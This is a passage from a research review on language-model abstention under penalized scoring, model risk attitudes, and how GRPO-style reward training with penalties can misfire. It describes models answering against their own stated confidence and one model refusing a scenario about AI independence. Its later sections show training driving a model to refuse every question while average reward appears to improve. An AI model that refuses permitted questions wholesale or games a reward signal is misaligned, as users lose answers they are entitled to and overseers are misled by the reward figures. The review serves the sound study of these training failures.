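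When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the same choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18, and the released Tulu 3 went from 0.05 to 0.48. Wu and colleagues also found this kind of improvement when they posed the decision alone. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a question present, though on only 20 questions. But when they had to decide about their own answers with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Their ability to compare two numbers in a prompt did not carry over to decisions where they had to supply one of the numbers themselves.

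### Whether the model has usable confidence

Kumaran and colleagues give the best evidence that models have some internal measure of confidence that affects whether they abstain. The researchers first made GPT-4o choose among four options with no way to abstain. They calculated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy on a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

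GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could alter. They compared its activity on questions where it strongly favoured an answer with its activity on questions where it only slightly preferred answering to abstaining. The difference gave them a pattern they could add or subtract while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they subtracted the pattern at full strength, and on 7% when they added it. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, and about a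 quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. However, they built the pattern partly from the model's preference for abstaining, so it may have pushed the model directly towards answering as well as raising its confidence.

A model can abstain more often when it is less confident and still choose poorly which questions to answer. GPT-4o was right on 64% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it did so on more than half, and was right on only 69% of those it answered. Its measured confidence was a much better guide, since a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. If confidence follows roughly bell-shaped distributions, GPT-4o could have answered the same number of questions and been right about nine times in ten by choosing those with the highest confidence. The prompt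 may have made its choices worse, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when in fact every question had one.

GPT-5-mini seems better at choosing which questions to skip. In a separate test by Kalai and colleagues, it declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions without a scoring notice, and was right on 43% of those it answered. With a notice telling it never to abstain, it declined 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, which implies it got only about 9% of the additional questions it answered right. The Madrid pupils, by contrast, seem to have skipped questions they were nearly as likely to get right as the ones they answered, although the comparison is loose because a blind guess on their test had a one-in-five chance of being right.

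If a model has usable confidence but doesn't apply the threshold, someone else can apply it. Wang and colleagues kept an answer only when the model's stated confidence was at least t. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. The table shows four of them, with scores divided by 1 + λ so that different penalties are comparable.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the outside threshold |
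|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models have useful confidence but don't act on it, which is only partly right for this benchmark. All ten models still scored below zero with the outside threshold, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was far too high, and an outside threshold can't correct that.

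On GPQA Diamond, the outside threshold lifted three models slightly above zero at the same penalties. But GPT-5-nano's confidence almost never reached the threshold, so the rule removed nearly every answer and raised its score from −0.27 to exactly 0. Such an improvement shows that answering was a mistake, but not that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

For the outside threshold, Moon asked each checkpoint in a fresh conversation whether its own answer was true, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability it gave to "true" into a chance of being correct. At λ = 1, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, for an average score of 0.18. The "I abstain" line scored 0.05 because the models answered only 7% of the questions, though with 82% accuracy. At λ = 3, the two methods' scores were too close to separate.

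The conversion also depended on the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the result at λ = 3 was worse than always abstaining. So even small models carry some information about their own accuracy, but turning it into a reliable probability requires known answers to similar questions. On harder questions, models may have little of this information. Given 200 difficult questions from a revised version of SimpleQA and a threshold of 75%, OLMo 3 declined to answer 88% of them and answered the other 24 incorrectly.

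### Why the studies disagree

Two of these studies tested GPT-4o. It never abstained on MedQA, even at λ = 100, but it abstained on 57% of questions in the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, where the prompt stated no penalty and warned that it is "better to be safe than sorry". The questions also differed, so the warning may not have caused the difference. But Moon's small models, tested on identical questions, also abstained more when simply told they could say "I don't know" than when given an exact threshold.

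The type of question probably also matters. The studies that found abstention rising with the threshold in large models used questions about obscure facts. Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used arithmetic, science and medicine, where a model often works through steps to an answer, which then looks like the result of an argument. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because abstention stayed nearly flat on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the tests.

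Question difficulty affects whether a score falls below the baseline. At λ = 3, OLMo 2 32B, a larger relative of one of Moon's main models, averaged +0.33 on the TriviaQA and PopQA questions, while the four leading models all scored below zero on the harder SimpleQA questions. A model that knows more of the answers can score well even if it answers carelessly, so OLMo 2's higher score doesn't mean that it is better at judging when to answer.

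The results may also differ because some researchers stated a threshold and others a penalty. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both in a small comparison, and in Moon's test the two versions produced 20% and 24% abstention. However, Moon's penalty version also told the model to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. In the two studies with flat abstention, the prompts gave only the points, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. Moon tried this kind of prompt on the released OLMo 3, with penalties of 1, 3 and 4. The model answered 40%, 42% and 46% of the questions, so it answered slightly more often as the penalty increased. For this model, at least, neither including the threshold nor leaving it out produced a better response to the stakes.

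Kumaran and colleagues found that even paraphrasing an instruction can change how often a model abstains. With the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. They generated 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention when the threshold was 100%. For the main experiment they chose the one that reached 100% abstention. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option. Their results therefore describe models and prompts that already produced a fair amount of abstention, and are weaker evidence of how common abstention is.

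The effects of model size and generation are harder to assess, because no two of these studies gave small and leading models the same prompts and questions. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger version responded more to the threshold in the probe. This fits the clearer response Kalai and colleagues found in much stronger models. But DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much larger or newer than Moon's main models, barely responded in RiskEval.

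A student who can follow the Madrid instructions can usually follow a rewording of them. In these experiments, the wording often affected models more than the size of the penalty did, and a model's response to one version of the rule poorly predicted its response to another. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested were the most like human examinees, because they responded to the stated number, mostly in the right direction. Their negative scores at λ = 3 and 9 could come from applying the threshold too loosely or from overestimating their own accuracy. Moon designed a probe to distinguish these explanations but ran it only on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The newest models in any of these experiments came out in late 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

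## Tests of whether models have stable risk attitudes

Researchers disagree about whether models have stable risk attitudes, partly because they mean different things by "stable". A common claim is that models have none, and that this sets them apart from people. If that is right, leading models may not have more taste for risk than the Madrid pupils, even though the models answered too many questions at high penalties and the pupils answered too few. An examiner can also adjust the penalty for a test-taker's risk attitude only if that attitude stays the same from one test to the next.

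### How researchers measure a risk attitude

These tests usually offer gambles with stated odds, so that the choice doesn't depend on knowledge. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a coin flip that paid 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The coin flip pays 10 tokens on average. A model that prefers it to a sure 6 tokens but not to a sure 7 values it at about 6.5 tokens, which is called the certainty equivalent. The further this falls below 10, the more risk-averse the model. A model that simply maximizes the average payoff can have a certainty equivalent of 9.5, because the sure payments rise in whole tokens and the estimate is the midpoint between the last offer the model refuses and the first it accepts.

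To compare different gambles, researchers often fit a utility curve, a formula for how much each amount is worth to the person or model choosing. One standard curve, constant absolute risk aversion, is

u(x) = −e^(−αx),

where a larger α (alpha) means more caution. In an example from Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, someone with α = 0.01 per dollar values a coin flip for $100 at a sure $38, not $50. With this curve, choices don't depend on how much the chooser already has. A test-taker who follows it therefore uses the same threshold on every question, whatever the score so far, and answers when

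p > (e^(αλ) − 1)/(e^(αλ) − e^(−α)).

With risk aversion of α = 0.5 per point, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 50% to 62% when a wrong answer loses one point (λ = 1), and from 75% to 90% when it loses three (λ = 3). If a model had the same α in gambles and in exams, its choices in gambles would predict which questions it skips.

A curve fitted to a model's choices is informative only if it also predicts new ones. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) fitted many kinds of curve to the choices of six small models and tested the curves on new pairs of gambles. The best curve predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those made by a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, where random guessing would get about half right. A single number for risk aversion is therefore of little use in describing a model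 whose choices are this hard to predict.

Irrelevant details can affect a model's choices even when a curve fits those choices well. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. All 12 were risk-averse, but their estimated risk aversion differed nearly fourfold. By these estimates, Qwen3 8B would prefer a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% to one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral 3 8B would prefer the safer one. The models reliably rejected portfolios with both a lower return and a higher risk. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models favoured one because of its position, and adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two.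 These effects matter most when a model is nearly indifferent between the options.

### Six models on three tasks

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for stability. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone through hidden crosswinds, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and dividing money among more and less volatile assets. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions, which the researchers scored on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers then fitted a curve for the expected decision at each level of reported danger and used the area under it to measure risk attitude. Two participants who report the same danger but act differently get different scores, so the measure should separate willingness to take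 risks from misjudgment of the danger.

Within a task, a model was consistent if it made the same decision whenever the reported danger was similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. Across tasks, the models were consistent if their order from most cautious to boldest stayed the same. Sun and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was 1.00 between the medical and financial tasks, but only 0.33 between the drone task and each of the others. With six models, a correlation of 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

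Grok 4 accounts for the whole gap. It was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, so its position relative to all five other models was reversed. Those five had the same order in all three tasks. Excluding a model after seeing the results makes the agreement among the rest look stronger, but three random orderings of five models would match only once in 14,400 tries, so the agreement is probably real. Still, one exception in six is a lot for someone who needs to predict how a particular model will behave in a new task.

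Agreement in rank is also a lenient standard, because all the models could become much bolder from one task to the next and still keep their order. Sun and colleagues note that the level of danger at which models changed their decisions varied between tasks. The test also relies on the models' own danger ratings, which is another weakness. A model that reports too little danger but acts on a more accurate assessment will look cautious. If it does this in every task, its rank may stay the same even though its risk attitude changes.

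### Money, tokens and outside incentives

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organization Rethink Priorities apply a stricter standard. They call a model stable if its certainty equivalent stays the same after irrelevant changes, such as rewording a gamble or reordering its options. They call it consistent if its risk attitude also stays the same after larger changes, such as higher stakes or a different beneficiary.

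Some recent models were almost perfectly stable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, most rewordings shifted the certainty equivalent by less than 0.01 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable, with a spread of 0.86 tokens across rewordings and a difference of 1.46 depending on whether it saw the sure payments together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but its figures measure spread, so larger numbers mean less stability.)

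Stable models were not always consistent. The table shows certainty equivalents when the tokens belonged to the model and when they belonged to a person. For gambles over hypothetical dollars, it shows the risk premium, which is the share of a gamble's average payoff that a model would give up to get a guaranteed amount.

| Model | Model's own tokens | A person's tokens | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
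|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

GPT-5.6 Sol ignored rewordings and beneficiaries, yet it still became more cautious as the dollar amounts grew.

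The researchers then tied the tokens to hypothetical outside incentives. They told models that the final number of tokens would determine how many extra processors an AI system received, how strongly its later responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person got, at $10 per token. Eight of nine models responded to at least one incentive. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards caution. When the tokens belonged to a person and were worth money, the certainty equivalent was 1.42 tokens lower for Kimi K3 and 1.20 lower for Opus 5 than when the tokens were the model's own and carried no incentive. It didn't change for GPT-5.6 Sol.

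Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more stable because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. Certainty equivalents moved towards neutrality over time, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Older models were also closer to neutral when they could reason before answering. In 21 settings that included realistic scenarios, context changed the risk attitude of GPT-4o in 10 and of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13, but it changed their successors' attitudes in only one, an investment decision for a teachers' pension fund. The older models could usually calculate the average too, but they more often based their choice on the story instead. Opus 5 doesn't fit the trend, since it was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic scenarios.

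If this explanation is right, many new models are stable because of a calculation, not a personality trait. The same calculation would be ideal on a penalized test, but a test-taker has to estimate p, whereas the gambles stated the odds, which were always 50%. The gambles also involved no losses, so they can't show whether a model would be loss-averse when wrong answers lose points.

### What the disagreement is about

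The two studies conflict partly because they judge consistency by different standards. When the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, all four of the newer models in the table became more cautious, but Sonnet 5 remained the most cautious and GPT-5.6 Sol the least. This counts as consistent by Sun and colleagues' standard but not by Mikaelson and colleagues'. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found a similar pattern in 50 models. When they multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the models' original ranking explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in the new one, depending on the task.

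Some of the conflict is real, though, because changing the beneficiary also changed how the models ranked by caution. Kimi K3 was close to neutral with its own tokens, at 9.60, but was the most cautious of the nine models with a person's tokens, at 7.76. Even a stable ranking would not be enough for an examiner, because the correction to the penalty depends on how cautious each model is.

The way models answer probably explains some of the differences in their risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model, but they tested mostly older models and allowed only single-letter answers with no reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues also found older models to be more cautious under this kind of condition.

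### The comparison with people

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models with survey respondents in four cities. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose between lotteries as that person would. They then fitted the curve U(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r = 0 means risk neutrality and higher values mean more risk aversion.

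| City | Respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models were more risk-averse than the respondents everywhere except in Hong Kong, where o1-mini was less so. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese also made GPT-4o more risk-averse for Nanjing, raising its r from 0.36 to 0.95. One Nanjing lottery offered an even chance of 3.85 or 0.10. According to the fitted curves, respondents valued it at about 1.82, and GPT-4o valued it at 1.51 in English and 0.67 in Chinese. These figures describe how the models simulate other people, and the models may choose differently when nobody assigns them a role.

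The claim that only people have stable risk attitudes also depends on how stable people's attitudes are, which researchers dispute. Sun and colleagues cite psychological research that treats risk attitude as a lasting trait that holds across domains. Mikaelson and colleagues cite studies by Weber, Einav, Charness and others in which attitudes to financial risk differ from attitudes to other risks, so someone may gamble with money but not with their health. They also cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people became more cautious as real stakes rose, much as the newer models did with hypothetical stakes. Ouyang and colleagues mention evidence that living through major economic events can permanently change a person's willingness to take risks.

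People's risk attitudes vary with stakes and subject matter, so it would be unfair to call models unstable for the same variation. There is better evidence that attitudes differ more among people than among models. On the three tasks used by Sun and colleagues, the 100 people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models clustered near the human average. Sensitivity to the order of options or the language of a prompt is a better reason to doubt a model's stability, although people also respond to framing, as the exam experiment in the Balearic Islands showed.

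### Why abstention rates do not reveal a risk attitude

It might seem simpler to infer a model's risk attitude from how often it abstains on a penalized test. This doesn't work, because overconfidence can produce exactly the same abstentions as a taste for risk. A test-taker who weighs lost points κ times as heavily as gained ones answers when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are greater than κλ. Suppose that the test-taker also overestimates these odds by a factor of m. Then they answer when

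p/(1 − p) > κλ/m.

Only the ratio κ/m affects the decision. At λ = 3, a model might answer whenever its true chance of being right is above 50%, although the threshold is 75%. It may judge its chances accurately but give lost points only a third of the weight of gained ones (κ = 1/3, m = 1). Or it may be risk-neutral but overestimate its odds threefold, mistaking a 50% chance for 75% (κ = 1, m = 3). A model of either kind would abstain on the same questions at every penalty, so testing more penalties wouldn't distinguish them. Real overconfidence may not multiply the odds by a constant, but an examiner would have to know its form to separate it from risk attitude.

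The effects of a prompt's wording can also be mistaken for a risk attitude. Moon's "I abstain" line made abstention far more common at the same threshold, which an examiner could read as a large increase in caution. Mikaelson and colleagues had a related problem with Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about how much independence an AI system should have, it refused to choose in 89% of attempts when the gamble came first, but in only 1% when the sure option did. They left the model out of their analysis because it refused so often, and they suspected it was reacting to the wording rather than the decision.

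Researchers can remove the ambiguity by supplying the odds, as in the token gambles and Moon's probe. They can also measure confidence separately, although models in the RiskEval experiments often acted against the confidence they had just stated. In the earlier SimpleQA results, GPT-5 answered too often at high penalties. Its close successor, GPT-5.1, was slightly risk-averse in the token gambles, which would make a model answer too rarely. If GPT-5 was similar, it more likely answered too often because it was overconfident or applied the threshold loosely than because it was risk-seeking.

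### How training changes a risk attitude

Developers can train a model to have a chosen risk attitude, whereas people bring their own to an exam. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match two preset levels of risk aversion. On portfolios not used in training, the model's measured risk aversion was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Training took about two and a half hours for the first target and less than an hour for the second.

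Wang, Li and Chen found that fine-tuning gave models a chosen risk attitude, but that showing them up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not. With the better training method, models made the choice that the target attitude implied in 85% to 98% of new gambles, even when the target was risk-seeking. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, fine-tuning changed the models' answers about health, ethics and social life much less than their answers about finance.

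To get broader effects, Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to behave like a character who is "risk-averse, not timid", without training them on the test's multiple-choice format. The two Gemma models also became more risk-averse about computing time and, to a lesser extent, about lives saved and other people's money. But the larger Gemma model became too risk-averse and turned down favourable gambles close to the intended cut-off. All four models also became more likely to choose immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

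Training can change a model's risk attitude unintentionally. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 178 example conversations meant to make them more harmless, helpful and honest. The models also became more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score reduced their appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They remained more cautious even when the prompt told them to take more risks.

Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers may change the risk attitude that the penalty was meant to allow for. If the developer measures κ before training and divides the penalty by it, the correction may be wrong by the time training ends. An examiner setting a penalty for people can avoid this problem by treating their risk attitudes as fixed, at least for the length of the exam.

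## Mathematical analysis of the penalty as a training reward

A student who understands penalized scoring can work out the threshold t = λ/(1 + λ) and answer only when their chance of being right exceeds it. Reinforcement learning instead makes better-scoring responses slightly more probable with each update. After many updates, a model may behave as if it were applying this threshold. But it may also end up with the wrong threshold or refuse every question, even if the penalty is exactly right for a test-taker who maximizes expected score.

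### How one training step works

Most of this analysis concerns GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each response gets a number called its advantage. In the simplest version, mean-centering, this is the response's reward minus the group's average reward. The algorithm then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

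Suppose λ = 1 and a group of eight responses contains two abstentions and six errors. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.75 and each error has an advantage of −0.25. The model becomes more likely to abstain on this prompt, and probably on similar ones too, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts.

If all eight responses are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, however large the penalty is. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call such groups silent. They calculate that if a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems.

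### Training can only reinforce what the model does

If a model abstains 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight responses (1 − 0.99⁸) will include at least one abstention. The other 92% contain only answers. Training on those groups can make one answer more likely than another, but they contain no evidence about whether abstaining would have scored better. At an abstention rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups include an abstention.

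In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, no model chose "I don't know" in about 70,000 responses to medical questions. If developers had trained those models with a penalty, the training algorithm would have had almost no abstentions to reinforce. By contrast, a student who has never left a question blank can start leaving blanks as soon as the instructions recommend it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many examples of a behavior reinforcement learning needs, using puzzles instead of exam questions. The researchers built small language models from scratch and trained them on games in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually removes an obstacle. If the tool fails repeatedly, the player should switch to another one. When switching was common enough in the original games, reinforcement learning taught most models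 to do it at the right moment. When it appeared in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs taught it, and training reduced these models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half.

The best predictor of success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and won. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when the researchers expected about 35 such groups, a 10% chance with about 10, and a 90% chance with about 80. When they extended training to four or eight times its original length, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. The figure of 35 varies with the training settings and comes from very small models, so developers can't use it to determine how many abstentions a chatbot needs. But the results suggest that developers should count a model's abstentions before training it with a penalty.

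Even when the best response does occur, training can make it less likely. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove that this can happen in a single step if another response also beats the average reward. Suppose that λ = 1 and that a model abstains on a question 70% of the time, gives a wrong answer 29% of the time and gives the right answer 1% of the time. The average reward is −0.28, so both abstaining and the right answer are better than average. But the model abstains 70 times as often as it answers correctly, so the step reinforces abstaining far more. One large step of the basic algorithm would raise abstention to about 78% and lower the right answer to 0.92%.

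The same thing can happen over a whole training run. In a simulation with 100 options, Jiang and colleagues started a policy close to an option with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training left it there, although another option had a reward of 1.0. On a penalized test, a model could get stuck on abstaining in the same way, because abstaining always scores higher than a wrong answer and requires no knowledge.

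### Why the usual objective is risk-neutral

Reinforcement learning normally aims to maximize the average reward. This objective is risk-neutral because it does not depend on how widely the rewards vary. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes the usual algorithms for training models to reason, including GRPO, as still centred on average reward. In principle, then, a developer who wants a threshold of 75% can set λ = 3 without the correction for loss aversion that an examiner might want to make for people.

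Developers can also choose an objective that isn't risk-neutral. Jiang and colleagues use one equivalent to applying the curve u(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α, which for positive α leads to the same choices as the curve that researchers fit to gambles. The objective is risk-averse when α is positive and risk-seeking when α is negative. At λ = 1, the threshold for answering is 50% with the standard objective, 73% with α = 1 and 27% with α = −1. Jiang and colleagues chose a risk-seeking objective to encourage a model to explore unusual solutions to mathematics problems. With penalized scoring, the same choice would also encourage guessing.

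Training on a risk-neutral objective doesn't guarantee a risk-neutral model. Training may stop before the model reaches the best policy, and what a model learns from penalized questions may not carry over to gambles about money. The training algorithm can also change the objective without the developer intending it.

### How group normalization erases the penalty

After mean-centering, the original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step, called group normalization, keeps updates at a similar size when rewards are on different scales. But it can also remove the effect of the penalty's size, because changing the penalty changes the scale of the rewards.

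The table returns to the group with two abstentions and six errors.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Abstention, mean-centering only | +0.75 | +6.75 |
| Error, mean-centering only | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Abstention, normalized | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Error, normalized | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With mean-centering alone, the larger penalty makes every advantage nine times as large. After normalization, the two penalties have exactly the same effect.

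*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group of responses has only two different rewards, the values of those rewards do not affect the normalized advantages. If a fraction f of the responses receive the higher reward, their normalized advantage is √((1 − f)/f), and the others have a normalized advantage of −√(f/(1 − f)).

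The size of the penalty affects the normalized advantages only in groups that contain right answers, abstentions and errors. In a group with two right answers, two abstentions and four errors, the normalized advantage of an abstention is 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.89 at λ = 9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 did not solve the problem.

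Normalization can also move the threshold. Suppose a model has become so cautious that a typical group contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's normalized advantage is then +√7 (about 2.65) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Right and wrong answers count equally, as they would at λ = 1, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

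*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of λ = 4.5, where the threshold for answering should be 82%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, because 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65. But its average normalized advantage is 2.65 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about +1.06, so training makes the model answer more often, and the threshold falls from 82% to 50%.

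This reversal happens only when there is fewer than about one answer per group. When answers are more common, training still discourages those with a 50% to 82% chance of being correct. The two effects balance at an answer rate that depends mainly on group size. Doubling the group would roughly halve how often the model answers such questions, even with the same questions and penalty.

Che and colleagues confirmed that the size of the penalty can have no effect on the update by training a small decision layer on top of an otherwise unchanged 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the model gave fewer than about one answer per group, the update was the same size for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Even with more answers per group, normalization greatly weakens a harsh penalty. For a question with a 30% chance of success, they calculated that raising the penalty λ from 1 to 50 only doubled the pressure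 to abstain, compared with an 87-fold increase without normalization.

Normalization also means that raising the reward for abstaining changes the advantage of every other response, because it changes the group's average and standard deviation. On an exam, giving more credit for a blank doesn't change the marks for a correct answer. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised the reward for abstaining on hard questions. Abstention improved by 0.15% on their measure, but accuracy fell by 0.76% compared with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

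The obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that mean-centering alone gives advantages in the correct proportions on average, while the division biases them in a way that depends on the model's current behaviour. But removing this normalization has risks. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model received separate rewards for calling software tools correctly and for formatting its replies. The model used the right format 76% of the time with normalization and never used it without. He et al. saw no such harm when they removed normalization from ordinary training on right and wrong answers, where average accuracy was 58.2% without it and 58.5% with it.

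### How a correct rule can lead to refusing everything

Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a penalty but without normalization can still make a model refuse even questions it would almost certainly get right.

They first consider an idealized model with a separate adjustable setting, v, for each question. The model answers with probability a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so a high v means that it nearly always answers and a very negative v means that it nearly always abstains. Answering has an expected score of m = (1 + λ)p − λ. Training changes v at a rate of

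a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Here v₀ is the setting before training. The term with β (beta) represents the anchor, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The setting stops changing when the expression in square brackets reaches 0, at v = v₀ + m/β. If β is small, v ends up very high when m is positive and very low when m is negative. The model therefore answers when p is above t and abstains when p is below it, as an ideal examinee would. In a simulation, this kind of policy made the correct decision at every confidence level that Che and colleagues checked.

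A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that makes it decline one question can make it decline others. Suppose that λ = 4.5, and that a model has a 25% chance of being right on the 80% of questions that are hard and a 95% chance on the 20% that are easy. On average, it loses 3.125 points for each hard question it answers and gains 0.725 for each easy one. If a single setting controlled every decision to answer or abstain, the pressure to abstain from the hard questions (0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5) would be about 17 times the pressure to answer the easy ones (0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145).

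| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers every question | −2.36 |
| Refuses every question | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | +0.145 |

A model in this situation can raise its average score from −2.36 to almost 0 by refusing every question. In the case Che and colleagues analyse, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer who watches only the average reward will see steady improvement while coverage falls towards zero. A student who declines hard questions on an exam, by contrast, doesn't become less willing to answer easy ones.

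Easy questions may not get the model to start answering again, even though answering them would raise its score above 0, because the factor a(1 − a) shrinks as the model stops answering. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. This is the same sampling problem as before, except that answers are now rare instead of abstentions. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, more than 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so they provide no information about whether answering would raise the score.

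A model that has stopped answering can gradually learn to separate easy questions from hard ones and start answering again. But in the cases that Che and colleagues study, the signal that separates them can affect the decision to answer only within limits, and recovery can take far longer than the collapse.

### Why the anchor does not prevent the collapse

Developers often rely on the anchor to keep a model from changing too much. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective as the average reward minus the anchor term, which is β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the original model's. If a model starts to refuse questions it used to answer, the anchor should discourage that change.

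In the formula for v, however, a(1 − a) multiplies the anchor as well as the reward. The standard KL divergence averages over the responses the model currently gives. Once the model has almost stopped answering, answers have almost no weight in that average, so the pull towards answering disappears along with the reward for it.

The anchor also does too little to discourage total refusal. For a model that originally answered each question 88% of the time, refusing everything has a KL divergence of −ln(0.12), or about 2.1. Che and colleagues give typical values of β as 0.001 to 0.05, so the anchor subtracts at most 0.11 points per question. In the example above, a model that answers 88% of the time loses about 2.1 points per question, nearly 20 times as much.

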